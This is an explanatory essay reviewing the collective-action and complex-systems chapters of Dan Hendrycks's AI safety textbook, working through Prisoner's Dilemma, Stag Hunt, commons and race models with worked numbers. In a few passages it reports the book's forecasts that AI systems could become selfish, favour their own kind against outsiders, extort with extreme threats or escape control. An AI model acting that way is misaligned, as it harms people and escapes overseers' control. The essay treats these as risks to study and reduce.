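# Collective action problems and complex systems in the Center for AI Safety's 2024 textbook

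## What is the textbook, and what does a reader need to know before its two chapters?

Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a university textbook on the dangers that artificial intelligence may pose to society and how to reduce them. Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Most of the book covers how AI systems work, how they fail, what values they should serve, and how governments might regulate them. Two of its eight chapters, "Complex Systems" (Chapter 5) and "Collective Action Problems" (Chapter 7), instead concern harm that arises when many parties, whether people, companies, states or AI systems, interact, and that nobody could trace to one bad actor or one faulty machine.

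Hendrycks has a doctorate in machine learning from the University of California, Berkeley. He developed the GELU, a mathematical function inside many neural networks, and created MMLU, a benchmark researchers use to compare language models. The two chapters rest mostly on theories from outside machine learning, which other people developed to explain thieves, armies, genes and ecosystems. His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, does research, teaches newcomers and campaigns. In October 2026 it supported Team Human, a campaign in which online video creators call for an international slowdown of AI development. Hendrycks's organisation therefore campaigns for a remedy to the problem he describes in the chapter on competition.

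The book is dated both 2024 and 2025. The Center put the text online in 2024, in time for a course that began that July, and Hendrycks posted a version to a preprint server on 1 November. The printed edition, from CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, has a 2025 copyright date. On the book's website, Hendrycks asks readers to cite it as 2024.

### Readers, course and reception

The publisher recommends the book to advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, but the Center's announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), addressed a wider audience of students and professionals with no technical background. The text is free online, and Hendrycks writes in the introduction that readers can skip the few formulas and still follow the main points.

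The Center teaches the book through a free online course. Participants spend nine weeks on readings and small-group discussions, at about five hours a week, and then four weeks on a project of their own. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024), the course description, lists the subjects of these two chapters among the features that set the course apart from others on AI safety. It names complex systems theory, and also game theory, bargaining theory and evolutionary theory as ways to analyse competition. The Center had taught more than 500 students by June 2025, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a mailing-list message from Connor Smith (2025), one of its programme managers. Later that year, in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, his colleague Anders Edson (2025) invited political scientists to join the next cohort. They would know some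 of the borrowed theories better than they know AI. There is now also a shorter, updated course on Coursera. Its three modules cover AI's present abilities, its major risks, and governance, and none is devoted to game theory or complex systems.

Independent reviews of the book appear to be scarce. The cover carries endorsements from three computer scientists, which count for little as criticism because publishers print only favorable ones, but two are still informative. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a Turing Award winner, singles out the "clear-eyed account of the coordination problems", the subject of Chapter 7. Boaz Barak of Harvard calls the book the fullest exposition of "the case that AI raises catastrophic risks" and recommends it even to people who disagree with some of the arguments. He is praising a well-made case rather than a neutral survey, and his reservation is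 worth keeping in mind when reading the two chapters.

### Where the two chapters stand

Hendrycks divides the book into three parts. The first gives an overview of catastrophic risks and introduces the technology. The second, on safety, covers single AI systems (Chapter 3), the organisations that build and run them (Chapter 4), and complex systems (Chapter 5). The third covers the values that an AI should serve (Chapter 6), collective action (Chapter 7), and governance (Chapter 8). Chapter 5 is the shortest of the eight chapters, at 41 pages, and Chapter 7 is the longest, at 84. Together they make up about a quarter of the text.

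Chapter 7, in the third part of the textbook, covers what could still go wrong with many AI systems and many owners, even if engineers could make each system do what they intend and philosophers and the public agreed on what it ought to do. In the first chapter, Hendrycks sorts AI risks into four kinds: malicious use, races between developers or states, failures of organisations, and AI systems that escape control. He pairs Chapter 7 with races, though he calls the pairing imperfect. He doesn't pair Chapter 5 with any one kind of risk. He presents it mainly as a vocabulary for talking about very different systems, and as a reason to expect any of them to be hard to predict or steer.

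The introduction also gives an aim by which both chapters can be judged. Most people, Hendrycks writes, think about AI risk through "largely implicit conceptual models", and he wants to replace these with "explicit, time-tested models". An implicit model is a picture that someone reasons from without having examined it. Someone who pictures the danger as one rebellious machine will look to better engineering, and someone who pictures criminals with a new tool will look to policing. Neither picture accounts for two careful companies that each cut their safety testing because the other might do so first. Once someone writes a model down, with its agents, their options and what they get from each option, others can see and dispute its assumptions.

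A model can be "time-tested" in two ways. Its logic may be sound, in which case its conclusion holds for any agents that meet its assumptions, human or not. Or it may have described real cases well, which here were wars, markets, fisheries and animal populations. Success in those cases does not show whether an AI company or a population of AI programs meets the assumptions. Hendrycks calls his frameworks "highly general" and applies them to individual people, corporations, states and AI systems alike. The logic is that general, but whether the assumptions fit has to be checked for each new kind of agent, and many possible disagreements with these chapters are about that fit.

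### Structural risk and the tall forest

Structural risk is the danger that the situation several parties are in, and the incentives it gives them, will lead to a bad result even though each party acts reasonably and every device works as designed. People usually explain disasters differently, by pointing to someone who meant harm or something that broke. Hendrycks mostly uses the word "systemic" for structural risk. He opens Chapter 7 with a line from the economist Thomas Schelling, "Micromotives do not equal macrobehavior", by which Schelling meant that a group's behavior cannot be inferred directly from what its members want.

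The chapter's clearest illustration is the Rockefeller forest of northern California, where the trees average more than 350 feet tall. Hendrycks treats the trees as competitors for sunlight. A tree benefits from its height only in so far as it rises above neighbours that would otherwise shade it, and every foot of growth uses resources and raises the risk that the trunk fails. If all the trees were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light and avoid most of this resource use and risk. But trees can't agree to stay shorter, so they compete to grow taller and all end up worse off.

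Some invented numbers show why no tree can escape the competition for height on its own. Suppose a tree gains 10 units of energy from sunlight when it is level with its neighbours, 14 when it is taller and 2 when they shade it, and uses 1 unit for every 50 feet of trunk. In a forest of 350-foot trees, each tree gains 10, uses 7 and keeps 3. In a forest of 150-foot trees, each gains 10, uses 3 and keeps 7. Every tree does better in the low forest, but that forest doesn't last, because a tree that grows to 200 feet among 150-foot neighbours keeps 14 − 4 = 10. In the tall forest, a tree that stops at 150 feet ends with 2 − 3 = −1. At any height, a tree that is level with its neighbours gains 4 more units by growing another 50 feet and uses only 1 more, so the trees keep growing until the wood can't support any more height.

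Hendrycks finds the same pattern in careers and in armaments. People in a competitive profession work longer hours than they would like because anyone who cuts back alone falls behind, and states pay for armies whose main use is to match other armies. In each case, the parties compete for something limited and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value, such as leisure or money for schools. Those who refuse lose ground to those who accept, but once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has a larger share than at the start.

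From this he draws the chapter's main claim. He argues that AI would still pose risks even if every AI agent were loyal and every human operator well-intentioned, because their interactions could produce a result that none of them wanted. Loyalty does not prevent this because the people an AI serves have rivals. If two companies are in a race and each has a perfectly obedient AI, the AIs will compete on their behalf, probably faster than the companies would on their own.

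Hendrycks also makes the stronger claim that the result can be bad even when all the agents share the same goals. The forest example does not support this, because each tree competes for its own light. The trees' goals are of the same type but conflict, and trees that cared about the whole forest would stay short. The traffic jam he describes just before is a better example. The drivers' goals do not conflict, and they could all move at once if they started at the same moment, but they crawl because each can only react to the car in front. This is a failure of coordination, and a signal that everyone can see may fix it. A signal would not help the forest, where each tree would still gain by breaking an agreement to stay short. Because the two problems need different remedies, it helps to check which one each example in the chapter involves.

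He also writes that a collective of agents poses a danger greater than the sum of its parts. The warning is fair, but the examples show only that interaction can add danger, and it can also reduce it. Hendrycks's own Chapter 4 includes redundancy and the separation of duties among its principles of safe design, and both work because several components or people stand between a mistake and its consequences.

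### Dynamics among people and dynamics among AIs

Hendrycks divides the risks in Chapter 7 into two groups, though he says the division is crude. The first, which he calls multi-human dynamics, comes from the organisations that develop and adopt AI, above all corporations and states. His central worry is that competition could push them to hand more and more power to AI systems until humanity becomes a "second-class species". This could happen without any AI rebelling. Companies may cut corners on safety for fear that a rival will overtake them, and states may adopt military systems that could fail catastrophically because they fear losing a war without them. He thinks that convincing them of the danger may not be enough to make them careful, because they may still prefer the risk to falling behind.

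The second group, multi-AI dynamics, comes from AI systems that deal with one another under less and less human oversight. Here Hendrycks has three worries:

- Selection among AI systems may favour selfish ones, and may set parts of a system against the whole.
- The mechanisms that make AIs cooperate may also make them favour their own kind, turn on outsiders or cultivate a reputation for ruthlessness.
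- AIs may come into conflict, and may use threats on an extreme scale to extort what they want.

The evidence is stronger for the first group than for the second. The first extends patterns seen many times before, such as arms races and price wars. When Hendrycks wrote, the second was largely a forecast about systems with more independence than any then in use. The groups also overlap, because companies choose which AI systems to copy and sell, so pressure on the companies shapes the traits of the AIs.

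Unlike trees, companies can negotiate. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (October 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called on developers to jointly slow their most advanced work, and has noted that such a pact might breach antitrust law unless the government grants a waiver. On 29 September 2026 six American companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards. The newsletter suggests that these meetings could be the most important part of the accord if they turn out to serve as the waiver Amodei wanted.

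### The four borrowed fields

Chapter 5 draws on complexity science, which studies systems whose many parts affect one another so strongly that knowing each part separately is not enough to predict the whole. Chapter 7 draws on three fields. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Bargaining theory studies how parties with rival claims divide what they both want, and why they sometimes fight although a deal would have left both better off. Evolutionary theory studies how a population changes when some variants leave more copies than others.

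The fields assume different things about their subjects, which is a good reason to use more than one. Game theory and bargaining theory apply to agents that choose, or at least behave as if they did. Evolution requires only copies that differ and spread at different rates, so it can occur without choice. The forest can therefore be explained in two ways. In the first, each tree is a player that picks its height. In the second, short trees leave fewer seedlings, generation after generation, until the forest is tall. The second is closer to what happens to trees. Both may be true at once of companies, which plan and also go bankrupt.

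Much of this material is older than modern AI. In *Collective Action Problems*, its online summary of the chapter, the Center recommends Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), the political scientist James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) and the biologist Martin Nowak's "Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation" (2006). The online edition of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* has appendices that the printed book lacks, and three of them extend Chapter 7, covering evolutionary game theory, further mechanisms of cooperation and the causes of conflict inside a system. Hendrycks had already covered some of these topics in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), which he quotes in Chapter 7, and in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues.

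## How can rational agents produce an outcome that none of them wants?

Trees cannot negotiate or plan, so it is not very surprising that a forest ends up worse off than it needs to be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model in game theory, two people who think clearly also end up worse off than they need to be. The game is small enough for a reader to check every outcome, and Hendrycks bases most of the game theory in Chapter 7 on it.

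The police have caught two would-be thieves, Alice and Bob, breaking into a house and are holding them in separate cells. The police can prove trespassing but need a confession to prove burglary, so they offer both suspects the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. If both confess, each serves three years. If neither does, each serves one. Hendrycks calls staying silent "cooperating", because it helps the partner, and confessing "defecting".

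He assumes that the players are rational and self-interested. Rational players act as if they were maximising their utility, a number representing how much an outcome is worth to them. Because the players are self-interested, only their own jail time counts towards that number. The table gives the payoffs as years lost, with Alice's first.

| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
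| **Alice confesses** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

Alice cannot see or influence Bob's choice, but confessing shortens her sentence by one year if he stays silent and by five if he confesses. Confession is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. Bob faces the same sentences, so he confesses too, and they each serve three years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent.

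This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Hendrycks adds that neither suspect would want to switch even if the partner switched. That is true here only because confession is dominant, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires only that each choice be best against the other player's actual choice. The difference matters if the payoffs change so that confession is no longer dominant.

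A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The only one available to Alice and Bob is the move from mutual confession to mutual silence, so mutual confession is Pareto inefficient. The other three outcomes are all efficient. Even the two in which one suspect serves eight years are efficient, because any change would leave the partner who goes free worse off, so an efficient outcome can still be unfair. Mutual confession does not meet even this weak standard, since both suspects would prefer mutual silence.

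Greater intelligence would not help the prisoners, because a more intelligent Alice would just conclude sooner that she should confess. Hendrycks's conclusion that intelligence alone may not ensure good outcomes therefore follows from the model for both humans and machines, if their payoffs have this structure.

### Which payoffs make a dilemma

Hendrycks generalizes the structure by replacing the prison sentences with letters. Each player gets *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *c* and the cooperator gets *b*. A player does better by defecting against a cooperator when *c* is greater than *a*, and against a defector when *d* is greater than *b*. Together the two conditions make defection dominant, and he writes that anyone who wants cooperation has to avoid this structure.

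But those conditions are not enough to make a dilemma. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, defection is dominant, but both players get 2 by defecting and would have got only 1 by cooperating. Two farmers who both switch to a better seed might have payoffs like these, and nobody would want to stop them. A dilemma also needs *a* to be greater than *d*, which gives the full order *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. The prison sentences fit this order: 0 > −1 > −3 > −8. Anyone who applies the model to a real case has to show that all the parties would be better off with mutual restraint, which is often the hardest part.

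### Changing the payoffs

Organised crime groups escape the dilemma by threatening to punish members who talk to the police. Hendrycks models the threat as a penalty for confessing equivalent to three more years in jail.

| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | −1, −1 | −8, −3 |
| **Alice confesses** | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

If Bob stays silent, Alice now does better to stay silent too, so mutual silence has become a Nash equilibrium. Mutual confession is still one, because a suspect whose partner confesses loses six years by confessing and eight by staying silent. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other does, and the hare if not.

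The size of the penalty for confessing determines which game the suspects are playing. Confessing saves a suspect one year if the partner stays silent, so any penalty above one year makes mutual silence an equilibrium. Confessing saves five years if the partner also confesses, so only a penalty above five years stops mutual confession from being an equilibrium. Hendrycks's three-year penalty makes mutual silence an equilibrium but leaves mutual confession as one too. If both confess, each loses six years instead of the three they would lose without the penalty.

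Alice's best choice now depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to stay silent. With a three-year penalty, she should stay silent if she thinks the chance that he will is more than one in two. That threshold falls to one in four with a four-year penalty and rises to three in four with a two-year penalty. A larger penalty is therefore useful even when both equilibria remain.

Hendrycks also notes that lowering defection's chance of success makes it less attractive. A penalty's effect likewise depends on how likely it is to be imposed. If the gang finds only one informer in three, a three-year penalty amounts to one year per informer on average, which only cancels the year that confession saves.

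Cooperation here means cooperation between the two players. When the burglars keep quiet, the householder and the police lose, and Hendrycks acknowledges that the model leaves out their interests.

### Changing what the players care about

Hendrycks's other remedy is to make the players more altruistic. Mutual silence has the lowest total jail time, so he argues that agents who valued their partner's payoff as much as their own "would converge on cooperation". This doesn't quite follow. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about the total years they serve, which is two if both stay silent, eight if one confesses and six if both do. If Alice expects Bob to confess, staying silent would add two years to the total, so she confesses too. The same is true for Bob, so mutual confession is still an equilibrium.

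Altruism does help a great deal. Like the drivers in the traffic jam, these suspects have the same goal, so a single message between them would be enough for both to stay silent. Even without a message, Alice should stay silent if she thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that Bob will. Mutual silence becomes an equilibrium once each suspect cares about a year of the partner's jail time more than a seventh as much as a year of their own. Mutual confession stops being an equilibrium only when each cares about the partner's year more than one and two-thirds times as much as their own, and few people are that altruistic.

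The claim is correct for some other prison terms. If a suspect who stayed silent while the other confessed served five years instead of eight, the pair would serve a total of five years if one confessed and six if both did. Alice and Bob would then stay silent whatever they expected of each other.

Hendrycks conflates changing values with changing payoffs when he discusses AI companies. He suggests targeting the companies' values, but his example is regulation, which changes their expected payoffs and could make them behave less selfishly. A company that obeys a rule because it fears a fine still has the same values, and may return to its old conduct if the fine lapses. If it cared about the harm, it would not need the fine, although, like the altruistic suspects, it might still cut corners if it were sure that its rivals would.

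### From two players to many

Most of the problems that concern Hendrycks involve more than two parties. His first example is a group project in which some members slack. If the others do the work, a slacker benefits without contributing, and if they don't, the slacker has at least saved the effort. He calls this free riding. In his payoffs, *b* is the benefit each member gets when everyone else contributes, and *c* is the cost of contributing.

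| | Everyone else contributes | Everyone else free rides |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **You free ride** | *b* | 0 |

In either column, you are better off by *c* if you free ride. If everyone free rides, everyone gets 0, which is worse than *b* − *c* as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with the rest of the group in place of Bob. The table leaves out whatever you gain from your own contribution, which is a harmless simplification in a large group.

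Climate change is one of Hendrycks's main cases. He reports that most people in a worldwide survey in 2021 wanted to avert catastrophic warming, yet most did not do what they thought necessary, such as eating less meat or driving less. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of 100 people can cut their emissions at a personal cost of 10, and that each cut prevents damage worth 50. Everyone shares the benefit equally, so each cut is worth 0.5 to every person, including the one who makes it. If all 100 cut, each has a net gain of 40. If nobody cuts, each gets 0. Someone who free rides while the other 99 cut gains 49.5, and someone who cuts alone loses 9.5. Whatever the others do, each person is 9.5 better off not cutting.

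Whether people face a dilemma depends on the size of the group. Among four people, each cut would return 12.5 to the person who made it, more than the 10 they gave up, so all four would cut without persuasion. Five people would break even, and six or more would face a dilemma, as do the billions of people who share the real climate.

Hendrycks offers two remedies, external coercion and mutual coercion. External coercion comes from an authority that makes contributing cheaper or free riding more expensive. His examples are fuel taxes, subsidies and lower bus fares, though lower fares aren't coercive in the usual sense. Mutual coercion comes from the group's own norms, for instance if people came to disapprove of short-haul flights. In the example, a tax of 10 on those who don't cut would work immediately, because it exceeds the 9.5 they save.

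Norms work differently, because their effect depends on how many people already follow them. Suppose that each person who cuts their emissions shows disapproval of those who don't, and that each disapproving person lowers a free rider's payoff by 0.2. With 47 such people the loss is 9.4 and free riding is still the better choice, but with 48 the loss is 9.6 and cutting emissions becomes better. A group that starts above that point tends towards full cooperation, and one that starts below it slides back to none, so the norm has turned the dilemma into a Stag Hunt for 100 players. Hendrycks says that the ratio of cooperators to defectors can affect how much cooperation a group achieves. This is true with a norm like this one, but not in his own table, where free riding has the higher payoff at every ratio.

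### Fisheries and pastures

A fishery poses a related problem, but its users do harm by taking too much rather than giving too little. Hendrycks mentions the depletion of fisheries and explains the mechanism with rainforests. Each user gains from taking more of a shared resource, and together they may reduce it below the level from which it can recover. He calls this collapse and stresses that it can happen even if everyone foresees it.

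The problem is also called the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin about herders on an open pasture. The American political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, gives a numerical example with two herders. If both limit their herds, each makes a profit of 10. If neither does, each makes nothing. If only one does, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11.

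The payoffs are in the same order as the prisoners', but this dilemma is much easier to fix. A herder gains only 1 by overgrazing, whether or not the other herder holds back, so a fine of slightly more than 1 makes restraint the dominant strategy and removes the bad equilibrium. The prisoners needed a penalty of more than five years for the same effect. Knowing that a situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not enough to tell how strong a remedy it needs.

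Hendrycks warns that if people hand a shared resource over to AI representatives, the AIs will inherit the same incentives and the problem will probably remain. This follows if each AI serves one user and has the same options as that user, but not if the AIs can do something their users could not, such as inspect one another's catch or make promises they cannot break.

### Do arms budgets and price cuts fit the model?

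Hendrycks grants that the Prisoner's Dilemma simplifies a great deal, then applies it to negative campaigning, price cuts and arms spending. He is most careful with campaigning, where he states his assumption that politicians value their reputation in itself. Parties that attack each other all end up with worse reputations, so on this assumption they all lose. If they cared only about beating their opponents, the game would be zero-sum. One party's gain would always be the other's loss, so no outcome could be better for both than another, and there would be no Prisoner's Dilemma.

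In the example of price cuts, two shopkeepers compete for the same customers. Suppose there are 100 customers, and a shop earns $3 from each at the high price and $2 at the low price. If both keep prices high, they split the customers and each earns $150. If both cut, each earns $100. A shop that cuts alone takes all the customers and earns $200, while the other earns nothing. These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a larger price cut might not. If the low price left a profit of only $1 per customer, a shop that cut alone would earn $100, less than the $150 it earned before, so neither shop would want to cut first. Real shops can also choose among many prices, and the best one usually depends on what the rival charges, so no single price is dominant.

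A larger difficulty is that the example leaves out the customers, as Hendrycks says. When both shops cut their prices by $1, the shops together lose $100 and the customers together save $100, so the customers gain from the outcome that the shopkeepers dislike. An agreement to keep prices high would be a cartel, and competition law is meant to encourage the kind of defection in this example. Whether an equilibrium is bad depends on its effects on everyone, including people who aren't players in the game.

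Arms spending looks like a better fit, since few outsiders benefit when two states match each other's weapons. Hendrycks says that if every nation cut its military spending by the same amount, none would lose relative power. This is true only if they start with equal budgets. If one state spends 100 and its neighbour 50, and each cuts 40, the first goes from twice its neighbour's budget to six times. Equal percentage cuts would keep the ratio, but the states would have to agree on what counts as military spending and believe each other's figures.

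The model also requires that each state would rather be the only one armed than live in mutual restraint. That may be true of a state that wants to conquer its neighbours, but one that wants only to be safe has little use for the advantage and would rather save the money. If both states want only safety, they are in a Stag Hunt, and they arm because each fears that the other will. Their budgets may look the same in either case, so we can't tell from spending alone which game they are playing. Reliable inspections might be enough to keep two frightened states from arming, but an ambitious state would also need to expect a penalty.

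A state also contains groups with competing interests, unlike the single player in the model. Generals, weapons manufacturers and residents of towns that depend on their factories may want the high military budget that treasury officials regret, and the government's "payoff" results from arguments among these groups. Firms have similar divisions, though a small shop with one owner comes close to being a single player.

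Dominance makes the assumption that players know the payoffs less demanding than it seems. Alice needs to know her own sentences, but she can ignore Bob's sentences, character and expectations, because confessing is best for her whatever he does. All of these matter in a Stag Hunt, so the assumption is more demanding in situations where cooperation is possible.

Self-interest is the assumption that ordinary behavior contradicts most plainly. Hendrycks describes compliance with health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic as a contribution to the common good, and violation as the dominant strategy. If that description were complete, nearly everyone would have broken the rules, but many people kept them. Vaccination and distancing also protected the people who took part, so for some of them compliance was not a sacrifice. Others presumably complied because they thought it was right or cared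 what their neighbors would think. He treats voting in a similar way, but the model doesn't readily explain why millions of people vote when a single vote hardly ever decides an election. The temptation to free ride is real in both cases, but the model is more useful for identifying it than for predicting how many people will give in.

### Groups that write their own rules

The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma can't change the rules, because they are in jail and the district attorney has set the terms. Ostrom points out that people who share a pasture or a fishery often can. She finds such models useful for explaining how rational people can produce an outcome nobody wanted, but dangerous when policymakers use them as metaphors, because they may then assume that the users are as helpless as the prisoners. Two opposite recommendations rest on that assumption, one that the state must control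 the resource and the other that someone must divide it into private property.

Ostrom explains in *Reformulating the Commons* that the standard model of a fishery has similar limits. In the model, the fishers seek short-term profit, anyone may join them, and they never talk to each other or try to close the fishery to newcomers. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a survey of three decades of research, likewise argues that the tragedy appears inevitable because of assumptions about people's motives, the rules and the resource. Faysse (2005) reviewed game-theoretic models of shared resources and found that most examine how users behave under given rules, while far fewer allow users to design new ones.

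Talking can do more to help people cooperate than the models predict. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom's research group, anonymous players who could not communicate took too much from a shared resource. When they could talk, they took less and earned more, even though nothing forced them to keep their word.

Her best-known field case in the chapter is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the researcher Fikret Berkes had studied. About 100 fishers worked there. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition raised their costs. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade developing a system by trial and error. Every September they list the licensed fishers and the usable fishing sites, which they space so that one net does not block the fish from the next, and the fishers draw lots for their starting places. Each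 day until January, every boat moves one site east. After that, the boats move west. This gives them all an equal chance at the migrating fish.

The rotation also makes violations easy to detect, and penalties depend on detection. A fisher who is due at a good site will turn up and find anyone who has taken it. He has good reason to object, and the other fishers support him because they want their own turns respected, so nobody has to pay an inspector. Ostrom reports that violations were few and that the fishers settled them at the local coffeehouse.

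Alanya is good evidence that 100 self-interested people can escape harmful competition without an outside authority to police them. It is weaker evidence on overfishing, because the fishers quarrelled over fishing sites, and their rules share out those sites without limiting the total catch. The state also had some role, as national legislation gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements, and the fishers deposited their signed list with the mayor and the local police every year. Ostrom says that self-government is "no panacea" and that her book includes failures as well as successes.

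Ostrom (1990) lists what long-lasting arrangements of this kind have in common. They have clear boundaries and rules that suit local conditions, and the users take part in changing those rules. They also have monitoring, penalties that rise with the offence, a way to settle disputes, and a government that at least recognises the users' right to organise. Larger systems are made up of smaller, nested ones.

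Group size alone cannot explain why some groups succeed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational members of a group will not pursue their common interest unless the group is quite small or something compels them. But Ostrom notes that Olson left open whether middle-sized groups would do so, and that he defined such groups by how noticeable each member's actions are, not by the number of members. By that measure, Alanya's fishers were a fairly small group, and drivers who each add a little carbon dioxide to the air are a very large one.

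Hendrycks's chapter cites none of this work. On the depletion of shared resources, he cites Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a history of societies that failed, and his references for the chapter don't include Ostrom, Hardin or Olson. The Center for AI Safety's updated online reading list adds a 2025 report on risks from multiple AI systems, but nothing by Ostrom. His "mutual coercion" comes closest to what the fishers did, but he describes it as norms and reputation, while they had a written list, a lottery and a timetable. His later discussion of institutions concerns rules that outsiders impose. The omission makes collective action problems, which he calls "seemingly intractable", look harder than the evidence warrants.

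*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, draws on this research. It lists community self-organising as a third type of solution, alongside government regulation and private markets, and de Neufville and Baum expect that AI will need a mixture. How much self-organising can contribute probably depends on whether AI companies can watch each other as easily as the fishers could. At Alanya, a fisher who cheated had to do it in daylight, in a boat on someone else's fishing ground. An AI company can shorten its safety tests without its rivals seeing, so it would have to let someone in to check before a similar arrangement could work.

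## Does the book's repeated game explain why companies and states race?

Alice and Bob meet only once, but the fishers of Alanya met on the same water every season, and anyone who took another's fishing spot could expect trouble the next day. Hendrycks models such repeated meetings with the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. He uses it to show how selfish agents can come to cooperate, and also to explain why AI companies and armies race. These two uses are in tension, because repetition gives players a reason for restraint that a single meeting does not.

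### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, Alice's choice today can affect what Bob does tomorrow. Suppose Bob is what Hendrycks calls a grudger, who stays silent until his partner confesses and then confesses in every later round. If Alice confesses now, she serves one year less in this round, but three years instead of one in each later round.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much she values the later rounds. Let *w* be the weight she gives the next round compared with this one, so the round after next counts *w*², and so on. All the later rounds together count as much as *w*/(1 − *w*) rounds today. She would serve two extra years in each to save one year now, so she should stay silent if 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 1, that is, if *w* is at least one-third. In the general game's notation, the threshold is (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *d*), which is (0 + 1)/(0 + 3) with these sentences.

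The weight can represent Alice's patience or the chance that there will be another round. If that chance is always one in two, she serves an average total of two years if she always stays silent and three if she confesses. If the chance is always one in four, she serves an average of one and a third years if she always stays silent and only one if she confesses.

Hendrycks writes that rational agents may cooperate where there is "sufficient uncertainty" about the future of their relationship, but he gives no threshold. The agents need a good enough chance of meeting again, not just uncertainty. If Alice thinks there is a one-in-five chance of another round, she is uncertain about the future but should still confess.

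He is right that a known last round is a problem. Nobody can punish a confession in the final round, so both players confess in it. Since they will confess in that round whatever happens, neither can gain by staying silent in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by ending their games at random. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where language models play an idealised AI race, every round from the fifth onwards has a 20 percent chance of being the last.

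But Hendrycks goes too far when he calls defection the dominant strategy in a game of known length. The backward reasoning applies when each player expects the other to follow it. Against a partner who copies her previous move, Alice would serve 15 years if she confessed in every round of a six-round game, but five years if she stayed silent until the last round and then confessed.

A long future does not guarantee cooperation either. If Bob is going to confess in every round, Alice should too, so permanent confession remains an equilibrium however much the future matters. Repetition therefore turns the dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. Suppose Alice must choose between being a grudger and always confessing. If the weight on the future is 0.5, she should be a grudger only if she thinks Bob is more than about 83 percent likely to be one too. If the weight is 0.9, a likelihood of about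 23 percent is enough.

### Why tit-for-tat does well, and when it fails

According to Hendrycks, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in the 1970s in which strategies for the repeated dilemma played one another in pairs. Tit-for-tat often won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so it punishes each defection once and then forgives.

Tit-for-tat never scores more than its partner in a match, since it never defects first. In six rounds against someone who always confesses, a tit-for-tat player serves 23 years and the partner 15. It wins tournaments because two tit-for-tat players serve only six years each, while two constant confessors serve 18 each. Hendrycks notes that its success depends on which other strategies are present. In a large population that contains only these two strategies, tit-for-tat does better on average only if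 more than 5 in 14 players use it.

Mistakes are tit-for-tat's main weakness. If one of two tit-for-tat players confesses by accident, the other confesses in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each alternates between serving eight years and none, an average of four per round, which is worse than if both had always confessed. A variant in Hendrycks's list, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after the other player confesses, which lets the pair end the cycle.

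Players may also disagree about what counts as a defection. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter on the governance of AI, suggests that organisations may come to see their own conduct as safer than their rivals'. If two companies both believed this, each would think it was only responding to the other, and tit-for-tat would make matters worse.

In larger groups, retaliation hurts everyone. In the example of 100 people cutting emissions, if everyone threatened to stop cutting for good after a single violation, the threat would deter free riding even at a weight on future payoffs of only (49.5 − 40)/49.5, or 0.19. But if each person had a one percent chance of slipping in any round, all 100 would get through a round without a slip only about 37 percent of the time, and cooperation would soon end for good.

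### The book's model of a corporate race

Hendrycks writes that iterated interactions can lead to "progressively worse outcomes for all". This does not happen in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, because the prison terms are the same in every round, and at worst the prisoners keep serving three years each. For outcomes to get worse from one round to the next, something has to carry over, such as a stock of weapons or a lead in research, as it does in the examples he compares to the game.

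He starts with chatbots, which some companies held back partly for fear of spreading misinformation. He describes the companies that released first as having switched from cooperating to defecting. They won attention and investment, and the others hurried to follow. This sequence fits the repeated game, but it also fits a single round in which releasing was the best move all along.

He uses a different model for the corporate race, which he calls Attrition. Two companies bid for a prize by choosing how much risk to accept. The company that tolerates the higher probability of catastrophe wins, provided that no catastrophe happens, and both bear the risk they have taken on. He reports that they will race up to an expected loss of one-third of the prize. If the prize is worth X, each is willing to accept a 33 percent chance of an outcome worth −X.

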